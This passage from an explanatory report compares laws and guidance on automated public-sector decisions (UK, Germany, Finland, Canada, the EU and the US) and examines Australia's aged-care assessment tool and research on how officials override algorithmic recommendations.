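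That can't be quite what the regulator intends, because the same draft lists refusing a benefit and determining a tax liability among its examples of legal effects. A better distinction might be whether the system has to establish any facts about the person, since even a simple age rule produces a wrong refusal if the birth date on file is wrong.

The regulator appears not to have published a final version of its draft guidance. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the old guidance will stay available until the new text is final. ICO's 13 November report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code of practice and gave companies that build AI agents until 20 November to submit evidence for it (Rijo, *UK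 ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). Agencies can use the draft guidance as a strong indication of what the regulator expects, but a court need not agree with it.

### Limits tied to discretion

*Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparative study by Ferrari Zumbini, explains that since 2017 German law has allowed full automation only where the authority has no discretion. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, a legal provision must permit the automation, and the authority must have neither a choice between outcomes nor a margin for judging how a legal standard applies. Software could therefore check a claimant's age, if legislation allowed it, but could not decide whether a job seeker had a reasonable excuse.

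Section 35a does not cover German tax offices or social security bodies, whose own provisions allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the case individually. A social security body that automates must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would miss. German tax returns have a free-text field for such facts, and an entry there sends the return to an official. This partly addresses the weakness in *British Oxygen*, where an unusual case depends on somebody knowing which rule to object to, because a taxpayer only has to describe what is unusual.

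Section 35a regulates only full automation. It does not apply if an official signs each decision, even if the official has wide discretion and follows the software almost every time. A claimant would then have to rely on the ordinary law about how officials use discretion, or on the GDPR.

Finland reached a similar rule through official liability. Its constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their actions, and in 2019 the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax authority for automating decisions without a clear basis in law or a clearly responsible official. Amendments in force since May 2023 allow an authority to decide a case automatically only if no part of it requires individual judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The system must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance, which in effect keeps machine-learning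 models from making the decision. A person who receives an unfavourable decision must generally be able to request a free review, which the authority cannot automate.

The Finnish legislation also requires an agency to adopt a formal decision before it puts such a system into use. The agency has to document the processing rules and assign responsibility for preparing and testing them and for monitoring the results. Particular officials are answerable for the rules used to decide a case, even though no official considers the case individually. A similar arrangement in Australia would at least have given someone a clear duty to notice that the job seekers' program was out of date.

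Ferrari Zumbini describes a general shift in which authorities exercise discretion beforehand, through the design of the algorithm. Finland's rules accept this shift and assign responsibility for it, while the British regulator's draft does not count designers as humans involved in the decision. The two positions are compatible because Finland's rules address who is liable, whereas the draft is concerned with whether anyone considered the person's case. An official who approved a formula can answer for it, but probably knows nothing about a claimant whose employer reported the wrong wages.

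### Duties that grow with the risk

Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. It covers technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgement, so a department cannot avoid the directive by having an official sign off on the system's output. Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire that places it at one of four impact levels, depending partly on how serious and how reversible the effects would be. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

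Much then depends on the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. It might rate a refused benefit as reversible, and so at the second level, because a tribunal can restore the benefit, even though back payments would not restore a home the claimant lost while waiting for the hearing. The directive is also an instruction from the government to its own departments, so a claimant would probably find it harder to enforce than a statute. It excludes national security systems.

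The main duties in the EU's AI Act similarly apply only to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Developers must design these systems to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support those people (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*).

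The Act also names automation bias, which is unusual for legislation. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that it requires developers to enable awareness of the bias and divides responsibility unevenly between developers and users. They also expect the duty to be difficult to enforce. An official who knows about automation bias may still have too many files to review each one carefully, and the organisation using the system usually sets that workload. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that ordinary compliance tests are also not well suited to such requirements.

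None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installed a system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the duties applied. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

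Another gap in the Act matters for public administration: it applies only to AI, which excludes software that merely carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, so the Act would probably not have covered it. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, covers automated processing of any sort.

In the United States, the White House budget office set the rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. As in Canada, adding a human reviewer does not exempt a system. Agencies must test and monitor such systems, train the people who operate them, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, offer a timely human review to those affected. They had until 3 April 2026 to document compliance and had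 to stop using systems that did not comply. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and an agency might argue that a score was only one factor among several and therefore not a principal basis for the decision.

The table shows how each design would treat the invented agency's refusals.

| Law | Does it cover the refusals? | Main demand | Likely way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only if review is a token, or perhaps if officials draw strongly on the recommendation | A real human decision, or a law authorising automation | Evidence that officials decide |
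| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Only without meaningful human involvement | Notice, representations, human intervention and a right to contest | Evidence that officials decide |
| German and Finnish rules on full automation | No, because an official signs | None | Already outside |
| Canadian directive | Yes | A human final decision at the higher impact levels | A lower score on the questionnaire |
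| EU AI Act | Yes, if the software is AI, once the duties apply | Oversight by competent people with authority | Purely rule-based software |
| M-25-21 | Yes, if the software is AI and its output is a principal basis | Testing, monitoring, oversight and human review | A waiver, or a claim that the output is secondary |

### What makes involvement meaningful

The laws and guidance apply in different circumstances, but their standards for human reviewers are similar. The reviewer must see the case while the outcome can still change and have the relevant information about both the person affected and the system. The reviewer also needs enough training to recognise when the output may be wrong, authority to depart from it, and enough time to use that authority.

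Legislators leave out time more often than any of the other four elements, though it is probably the scarcest. The British draft does not list it among its criteria, and the AI Act mentions only "support". If officials in the invented agency spent 20 minutes on each of the 31,000 recommended refusals, the work would take about 10,300 hours a year, or between six and seven full-time staff at 1,600 hours each. At three minutes a file, one person could do it. An agency that automates to save money will be under some pressure to choose the shorter time, and the wording of most of these laws would not clearly prevent it.

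EDPS treats sufficient time as the organisation's responsibility. It also says that reviewers should have "fitting intentions", meaning that they should be trying to reach fair decisions and prevent harm. This condition comes from earlier research and is not stated in the laws. Targets and managers heavily influence reviewers' intentions. An official whose appraisal depends on the number of files closed has a reason to accept the recommendation even if she has the training and authority to reject it.

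The ICO gives an example of sufficient human involvement. A clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the attendance data before deciding whether to issue a warning. The manager has the authority not to issue one. Understanding a count of late arrivals takes no special expertise, and a few minutes should be enough for the review. The case would be different if the manager signed 50 warnings at once without opening the records.

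Between 2014 and 2019, Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they could get. Advisers had formal authority to override it before it took effect, but according to the EDPS, they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. The system also presented its results in a way that made them hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under the British draft, the decisions would probably count as solely automated, even though every job seeker had a human adviser.

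### Token review and graded involvement

The main objection to a yes-or-no test for human involvement is that it rewards agencies for adding a reviewer, whether or not the reviewer improves the decisions. In Britain the safeguards apply only if there was no meaningful human involvement. An agency that adds an official at the end of the process can therefore stop telling people about the automated decision and offering them the special right to contest it. The claimant would have to show that the official's review was not meaningful, without having seen it.

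There is some evidence that organisations misjudge whether humans are meaningfully involved in their decisions. The British regulator engaged with more than 30 employers about recruitment software, and many described their tools as decision support. It concluded that the tools were often making decisions without meaningful human involvement, as Inside Privacy reports. The draft impact assessment by ICO (2026) also refers to inconsistent implementation across organisations. The findings about employers may not carry over to benefits offices, because the employers took part voluntarily and hiring differs from deciding benefit claims, but the incentive is similar. Ben Green's study of oversight policies argues that such policies can make flawed systems look legitimate.

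Summers argues against bringing back the old Article 22 and says the degree of human involvement should depend on how far a decision calls for empathy, judgement or discretion. Finland's rules already allow something like this within a single case, since an official can assess the part that needs judgement and leave the rest to the software. Ferrari Zumbini similarly proposes replacing the old division between bound and discretionary decisions with one between human, automated and hybrid decisions.

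Grading would let an agency use its officials' time where it is most useful. Suppose 21,000 of the invented agency's recommended refusals depend on fixed rules and 10,000 on a standard such as reasonable excuse. In the same 10,300 hours, officials could spend five minutes on each fixed-rule case and about 51 minutes on each of the others. A uniform rule would give every case 20 minutes, which is more than most age checks need and may be too little to weigh a disputed excuse.

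The weakness of this reply is that somebody has to assign the grades, and agencies would have a motive to classify decisions as mechanical. A decision that looks mechanical may also depend on a disputed fact. Robodebt's designers, for example, treated a person's fortnightly income as a matter of arithmetic. A yes-or-no rule is cruder, but a regulator can enforce it without agreeing with the agency about how much judgement a decision requires. The Dutch authority, for instance, could fine Uber without settling what role empathy should play in a decision.

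The potential for harm should count as well as the need for judgement. The calculation in *Johnson* involved no official judgement, yet it cost some families hundreds of pounds a year. A combination seems more defensible than either approach alone. The law could guarantee everyone who receives a serious adverse decision prompt access to a person who can change it, whether or not an official signed the original. Above that minimum, the amount of human work before the decision could depend on how much judgement the case needs and how much harm a mistake would do, as long as someone outside the agency can check how it classifies cases.

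## How systems narrow the choices open to officials

An official who has the legal power to change an outcome and enough time to consider it may still be able to do very little, because the software's designers may already have made the important choices.

### From the front line to the designers

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make public policy. They have broad instructions and too little time, so they develop routines for deciding whom to help and how thoroughly, and the public experiences those routines as the policy. Lipsky thought this did not always serve people well, because workers under pressure tended to favour easy cases and fall back on stereotypes.

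Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) that computers were moving discretion away from caseworkers. They studied student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands. Officials had once handled these cases largely by hand. Later they entered the facts on a screen and the software guided the decision. Eventually the software dealt with nearly every case, while staff maintained it and answered questions from the public. By then, the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turned the legislation into code were making many of the choices that caseworkers used to make.

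A programmer's discretion differs from a caseworker's. Suppose the law counts income that a claimant receives "regularly". A caseworker can look at one person's payslips and decide. A programmer needs a definition, such as three payments in thirteen weeks, which neither Parliament nor any official considering a claim has chosen. If 50 officials shared the invented agency's 100,000 annual claims equally, one official's odd reading of "regularly" would affect 2,000 claims, whereas the programmer's would affect all of them. But the programmer's definition is written down, so an outsider could find it and object to it, which is seldom possible with a caseworker's habits.

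Bovens and Zouridis were describing bulk decisions with few facts in dispute, and their account fits those best. Software can't take over the whole task when a person still has to interview the claimant or judge how badly an illness affects them. Officials then keep some discretion over what they enter into the system, even if they have none over the result.

### Rules fixed in code

A rule written into the program constrains officials most directly. If the law contains the same rule, officials lose no discretion, but the program's rule can differ from the law when the law changes.

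Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework uses software to track whether job seekers attend appointments and look for work, and stops their payments when they don't. The system continued to cancel payments under an outdated rule. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports that these unlawful cancellations began in April 2022 and went on for more than two years.

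The employment department knew about the 2022 amendment because it had developed it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated why the department's policies and systems had not been updated to reflect the change. A separate provision had led to automated cancellations for 45 job seekers, which continued until a pause in September 2024. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the software and called it "increasingly unstable", according to IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the Ombudsman's second report, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

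The statute gave officials discretion in this case, but they could not use it because the files never reached them. Retraining them would not have helped. An amendment takes effect on a fixed date, while new code needs a specification, money and a place in the release schedule. The obvious precaution is to switch off the automated step on the day the new law takes effect and leave it off until the software has been updated.

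### Locked fields and default outcomes

Software can also prevent an official from recording what she knows. If the invented agency's system filled in a claimant's earnings from the employer's report and locked the field, an official with a payslip proving the report wrong would have to ask another team to correct it. She would have the authority to decide on the right figure but could not enter it that day. A drop-down list of reasons can have a similar effect. If it offers eight acceptable excuses for a missed appointment and the claimant's is not among them, the official must either choose an inaccurate one or disregard the excuse.

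Agencies have sensible reasons for locking fields, since a lock prevents typing errors and makes fraud by staff harder. How much a lock restricts officials depends largely on whether they have a quick way round it, such as a free-text box that sends the case to someone with wider access. German tax returns include a box like this for taxpayers.

A default outcome is what happens if the official does nothing. In the Targeted Compliance Framework, the default was that the payment stopped. An agency could instead continue the payment until an official confirms the cancellation, so that a backlog would cost the agency money rather than leave claimants without any. Defaults matter less when officials review every file on time, but a busy agency may not often manage this.

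Defaults in decision-support systems also make one decision easier than another, even though the official's legal choice stays the same. If the screen opens with "refuse" already selected and a paragraph of reasons below it, the official can agree with one click, but to disagree they must delete the text and write something else.

### Sorting before an officer looks

Sorting determines how much attention officials give a case. Canada's immigration department began using a model to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, and extended it in 2022 to visitor visa applications from everywhere outside Canada. The model places applications in tiers by how complex they appear. The software approves eligibility for the most routine applications, and an officer then checks only whether something else, such as a criminal record, should keep the applicant out. Officers assess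 the other applications in full. The department reported that routine applications moved through the eligibility stage 87% faster, and stressed in its published impact assessment that the model never refuses applications or recommends refusal.

That is a safeguard, but the sorting still isn't neutral, because only applicants outside the routine tier face an officer who might doubt their finances or their plans to go home. Two similar applicants could therefore have different chances of a visa because one more closely resembled earlier successful applicants.

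Canadian officers have also used Chinook, a tool that shows details from many applications in a spreadsheet so that officers can process them in batches. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an applicant for a work permit complained that software had produced his refusal. The Federal Court answered that a visa officer had made the decision. This was probably enough legally, but it reveals little about what the officer looked at, or for how long.

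Sorting files for quick or slow review can also produce records that make the sorting look accurate when it is not. Suppose the invented agency divides its 31,000 recommended refusals into a quick queue and a slow queue of 15,500 files each, and that 1,000 recommendations in each queue are wrong. Officials spend four minutes on each quick file and catch 200 of the errors. They spend 36 minutes on each slow file and catch 800. The agency's records would show four times as many overrides in the slow queue, and a manager might reasonably conclude that the software had identified the difficult cases, even though both queues contained the same number of errors. The agency could find this out only by giving a random sample of quick files the longer review, much as the British benefits department mixes a control group into the advance requests it sends to staff.

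### Summaries that select what the official reads

An official who reads a summary instead of the file depends on someone else's view of what matters. The UK Home Office tested two language-model tools in asylum work, where caseworkers decide whether to believe a person's account of persecution, often from a long interview transcript. One tool summarised the transcripts and the other searched the department's guidance on conditions in other countries. The first saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case and the second 37 minutes, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

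The Home Office removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript. The time savings presumably come from the other 91%, so they don't include the time needed to find the bad summaries. In everyday use, the caseworker would be the natural choice to find them, and would need to read the transcript to do it properly.

References help a caseworker check what a summary contains, but they are much less useful for detecting what it leaves out, because an omitted sentence has no reference to follow. This is a serious weakness in asylum cases, which can depend on details such as a date that the applicant corrected or a question that the interpreter seemed to misunderstand. A summary that tidies up a hesitant account may make the applicant seem more or less credible, and the caseworker would not know that anything had changed.

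The legal opinion for the Open Rights Group found that a test of how these tools affect the quality of decisions was lacking. Such a test would not be especially hard to design. The Home Office could give the same closed cases to two groups of caseworkers, one with summaries and one with full transcripts, and compare the outcomes and the facts each group relied on. Time saved is easier to measure, but a saving of 23 minutes is worth less if caseworkers used to notice contradictions during that time.

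### Extra steps and time targets

Many systems let an official depart from the output only if she does extra work, such as choosing a reason, writing a justification or getting a manager's signature. A written reason helps the claimant and any later reviewer, and a pattern of overrides can reveal a fault in the software, but these steps also make it harder to disagree with the output than to accept it.

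An official in the invented agency who works seven hours a day and spends 20 minutes on each recommended refusal can finish 21 files. If an override takes another 40 minutes of paperwork, she finishes two fewer files for each one, so she would finish 15 on a day with three overrides. The agency's 1,000 overrides would take about 670 hours of paperwork a year, which is not much for an organisation of that size, but an official with a daily target of 21 files would miss it whenever she overrode a recommendation. The paperwork can therefore discourage overrides even if no manager does.

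The agency could reduce the imbalance by asking officials for reasons when they agree with the software as well as when they override it. Writing reasons for two minutes on each of the 30,000 accepted refusals would take 1,000 hours a year. That is more time than the overrides take, and officials might just paste in a standard sentence, but agreeing with the software would at least require some effort.

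Time targets strengthen every other constraint. An official with five minutes has to accept a locked field that one with an hour could easily work around. Managers also tend to treat the time that software saves as spare capacity. If the Home Office raised its caseload targets to reflect the 23 minutes saved, caseworkers would no longer have time to go back to the full transcript, even though no rule would forbid it.

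### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool combines most of these constraints. The tool helps to decide how much publicly funded care an older person receives at home. An assessor, usually a nurse or another health professional, interviews the person and records the answers. The questions fall into 13 sections, on subjects such as health, social support and the home (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *How aged care needs assessments work*). An algorithm then uses the answers to assign one of eight funding levels for ongoing support, according to the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025). A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue.

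Under the Aged Care Act 2024, assessment delegates approve access to services (section 65) and decide the level of support (section 78). Section 78 decisions must follow criteria, methods or procedures set out in the rules, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law. The algorithm works in three layers, considering what the person can do, how far their needs are already being met, and then "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar needs.

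#### The 2023 trial

The tool stems from a royal commission's 2021 recommendation to replace the existing aged care assessment processes with a single one. Developers adapted the old assessment form, collected data from more than 2,000 people and refined a prototype, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023). A larger trial began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments in three months.

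When the department later told assessors to accept the algorithm's result, its prepared answers repeatedly cited the trial's 22,000 assessments. The trial, however, was meant to gather data for building a classification system. A large dataset can make a good algorithm more likely, but it doesn't show that the finished algorithm gives people the right level of care.

In its review of the trial, the consultancy Taylor Fry examined whether the data were complete, reliable and free of bias, but did not review the modelling. Its opinion mainly concerned a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024-25. Taylor Fry thought it prudent for such systems to operate "without direct funding implications for a period before full implementation". The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

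The trial also produced little data on some needs. Fewer than 3% of the people in it, or about 660, completed any one of the scales for incontinence or depression in old age. Taylor Fry thought most people had not met the criteria for those questions. Assessors also rarely used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. The algorithm may be adequate for common needs but less reliable for unusual ones, where an assessor's judgement would be most useful.

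#### The instruction of October 2025

The new Act and the Support at Home programme began on 1 November 2025. Just before then, the department issued a revised manual that limited when assessors and delegates could override the tool. The manual still allowed overrides to recommend short-term help (such as restorative or end-of-life care) or a place in residential care, but not to change someone's ongoing home-support level, for example from level 3 to level 4.

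The software did not enforce all of these restrictions. Assessors who overrode a result had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that did not fit the guidance with the assessment organisations. It promised a "supportive and educational approach". But these organisations are contractors that had won five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion in total, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, and few of them would want a reputation for overriding. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 6* (2026) still has instructions for both accepting and overriding an outcome, although most of the permission to override has been withdrawn.

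The department justified the instruction by arguing that the rules define each funding level so precisely that a delegate cannot legally approve a different one. If that is right, the duty not to fetter discretion gives an older person little help, because the delegate has no discretion over the level. Although she is the named decision-maker, her job on this question is only to confirm the result.

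That argument may have a gap. In October 2025 a departmental official noted in an internal email that the rules set out the first two layers of the algorithm but not the regression equations in the third. The official did not regard the algorithm as a black box and thought independent experts could examine it. Still, a person whose level depended on the third layer might ask whether the delegate had followed criteria "prescribed by the rules", and it isn't clear how a court would answer.

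According to the prepared answers, assessors could not override the outcome for First Nations people, although they should consider culturally appropriate assessment tools. When asked about hardship or other extenuating circumstances, the department pointed to the three layers. Both answers assume that an assessor can express anything important about a person through the questions.

Assessors still influence the result somewhat, because they decide how to record what they see. The department makes the same point when it calls their clinical judgement critical to a good assessment. An assessor who is sure that someone needs level 5, but sees level 4 on the screen, might therefore go back and describe the person's difficulties as more severe. An honest override with a stated reason would be far easier to check than an exaggerated answer about how well the person climbs stairs.

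#### The Ombudsman's findings

By April 2026 assessors were already complaining that the tool "handcuffs" their judgement, and hundreds of older people had reported being downgraded, according to Aged Care Insite's trade news page *Integrated Assessment Tool*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation that month. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) called human oversight, transparency and review essential.

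The Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman agreed that assessors had no legal authority to replace the result, even when they considered it clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's answers led to a result, and considered that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", a description the department's own official had rejected a year earlier.

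The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an expert with the equations could examine the algorithm, but an older person with only a letter could not. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report came out. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce individual results. The report also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt. One was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, offer people a way to have them reviewed, and publish the algorithms and rules they use. The other was that the government should set up a body to check how agencies automate decisions.

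In reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024-25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The Aged Care Guide (2026) reports that similar questions to officials in the Senate had already revealed that nobody trialled the algorithm before its introduction and that the department did not consult care providers or consumer advocates before removing the override.

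The investigation did not test whether the clinical results were right, or how often they were wrong. Its criticisms are serious, but they therefore concern how the department ran the system, and the algorithm could still be accurate for most people. The best indication of the error rate comes from cases where people sought a review. Officials had changed 132 of those decisions and upheld 92, but people who seek a review are not a random sample.

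#### Parliament and the new review route

The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" this. The Senate had already passed a bill to restore the override, but the government moved to shut down debate and the bill stalled, as Aged Care Insite (2026) reports. Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on aged care, had introduced the bill in June 2026, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026).

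The government preferred a narrower arrangement. In July it announced that clinical delegates could refer complex cases to the department when the result did not reflect a person's needs, according to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year.

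| Way to change a result | Who can start it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Override in the software | Assessor or delegate | Short-term pathways and residential care, but not the level of ongoing home support |
| Correction | Delegate, within 42 days of the decision | Errors in the assessment |
| Reconsideration | The older person or a registered supporter, within 28 days of the notice | The classification decision |
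| Referral of complex cases | Clinical delegate | Results that do not reflect the person's needs, with the department deciding |

A reviewer reconsidering a decision presumably has to apply the same criteria as the delegate, so a request for reconsideration is most likely to succeed when the assessor recorded something wrongly. It may do little for a person whose answers are correct but whose needs the algorithm weighs badly. Referral is meant for that person, but the delegate who has the clinical details can only ask someone else to decide.

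### Equal treatment and individual judgement

The department makes a serious argument for uniformity, which is that aged-care funding is limited and standard criteria share it out consistently. An assessor who raises one person's level spends money that could have gone to someone in the queue whom she will never meet. According to the national audit office, about 113,150 people were waiting just for an assessment in October 2025. Sympathy for the person being assessed is a poor way to ration care, and articulate families are probably better at attracting it.

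Officials can also use their discretion very unequally. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombian applicants in Miami had an 88% chance of success with one immigration judge and a 5% chance with another. Differences in the cases could not plausibly explain a gap that large. The invented agency might have a milder version of the problem. Suppose ten teams each handle 3,100 recommended refusals, and one team overrides 250 of them while another overrides 20. A claimant would have about an 8% chance of an override with the first team and less than a 1% chance with the second. Removing the override would end that particular unfairness.

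The value of equal treatment depends on which facts the system uses to compare people. Two people with the same recorded answers get the same level of support, even if one of them has a daughter next door who is about to move away, because no question covers this.

Monitoring erratic overrides is better than abolishing them. An agency can require a written reason for each one, have a second clinician check a sample, and publish how the rates differ between teams. If the team with 250 overrides is finding real errors, the software needs correcting; if it is merely being generous, its managers can deal with that. Without overrides, the agency loses this information and has to wait for complaints and reviews from people able to pursue them, and older people in poor health are poorly placed to do so.

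The effect of any such power would depend heavily on its wording. "Clinically inappropriate" is a test that one nurse can apply and another can check. The Ombudsman's alternative ground, "not in an older person's best interests", seems too loose for a rationed service, because almost anyone would be better off with more help. A delegate who applied that ground literally could raise nearly every result, which would justify the department's worry about the budget. A power limited to clinical needs that the questions miss or the algorithm weighs badly would keep most of the consistency the department wants.

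Australia has considered the opposite approach for disability support. In December 2025 the Guardian reported on plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme under which software would generate a person's budget from a standard assessment and staff would have no discretion to amend it. The review tribunal would be able to send a case back for a new assessment but not change the budget itself. This would remove judgement from both the official and the body meant to correct the official. The aged-care dispute suggests that an agency should find out how often its algorithm is wrong before removing judgement from either.

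## How officials respond to automated recommendations

The power to override software helps people only if officials tend to use it in the right cases. Researchers studying this in laboratories, courts and benefits offices have generally found that officials don't obey software blindly, but don't reliably correct its mistakes either.

### Three kinds of mistake

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. An official makes an error of commission when she accepts a wrong output, such as a recommended refusal that counts the same wages twice. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software gave no warning. In the invented agency, officials never change a recommended grant to a refusal. It seems likelier that they don't look hard at files the software has not flagged than that the software is right about all 69,000 grants.

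Selective adherence means that officials follow a recommendation when it matches what they already believe. An official who suspects that young men exaggerate their illnesses might accept every refusal recommended for a young man but check those recommended for older women. The decisions would then be unequal even if the software treated both groups alike.

Officials also depart from correct outputs, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of child-welfare staff, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues describe it as the opposite of automation bias and suggest that the type of task and the level of automation indicate which of the two will dominate. More recent experiments have found both in the same groups of people.

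### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose 2,000 of the invented agency's 31,000 recommended refusals should have been grants. Officials override 1,000 of the 31,000 recommendations. The override rate is 3.2% whichever files they choose, but the number of wrong decisions depends on which files those are.

| How officials choose the 1,000 overrides | Wrong refusals corrected | Correct refusals turned into grants | Wrong decisions remaining |
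|---|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Correctly half the time | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| At random | 65 | 935 | 2,870 |

Without overrides, there would be 2,000 wrong decisions. Each correct override removes a mistake and each incorrect one adds a mistake, so overrides reduce the total only if more than half of them are correct. This is difficult because about 94% of the recommended refusals are correct. The required share is lower if a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant. If the agency regards a wrong refusal as three times as serious, officials need to be right in just over a quarter of their overrides, but overriding refusals at random would still do more harm than good.

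*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges saw a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Their legal task was to release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. They overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, rejecting 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

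A lenient judge may override often without being any worse at predicting misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it from similar defendants whom other judges had released, because the court assigned judges more or less at random within each shift.

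On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, and the journal version of Angelova and colleagues' paper reports that they did so in both accuracy and fairness. The two groups overrode at similar rates, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court manager could not have identified the better judges from override rates alone.

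The more accurate judges seem to have differed from the less accurate ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the more accurate judges attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate ones attached far more to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain other people with low risk scores, but there was no detectable change in misconduct.

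These figures may not carry over to a benefits office. Bail judges in that city had one narrow, measurable goal, while no later event shows whether an official was right about a reasonable excuse. Even in criminal courts, judges can override a score because they are pursuing a different goal. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied the introduction of risk scores in Virginia's criminal sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were systematically lenient with young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend, because courts have long treated young people as less blameworthy. That leniency may have been quite defensible as sentencing, even though it was poor prediction.

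Very low override rates are also ambiguous, because they can mean either that the recommendations are good or that officials rarely have a real chance to disagree. In 2015 the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers had changed the category the software gave to an unemployed person in fewer than one case in a hundred. The advisers' workloads and pressure from some managers make the second explanation more likely. Agencies can also make officials look more or less independent by changing the denominator of the override rate, for example from recommended refusals to all claims.

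Rates of departure also change with the resources available. Caseworkers in St Louis place homeless households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer but more stable. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, reconstructed the caseworkers' usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. Departures in favour of a type of housing were more common when people had recently left that housing and freed up places. They also peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year, although staffing and intake schedules could explain that.

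One model assumes that officials can make only a limited number of overrides, since places, time and managers' patience all run out. An official should use an override only if the gain is at least the expected value of saving it for later. Suppose a benefits official has two files left and time to override one of them. If half of all files offer no gain, and the other half offer the claimant an average of £40 a week, saving the override for the last file is worth £20 a week. She should use it on the first file only if the gain there is £20 a week or more. A colleague with no limit would correct every error she found, so the two officials could have different override rates even if their judgement was equally good.

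### Experiments on selective adherence

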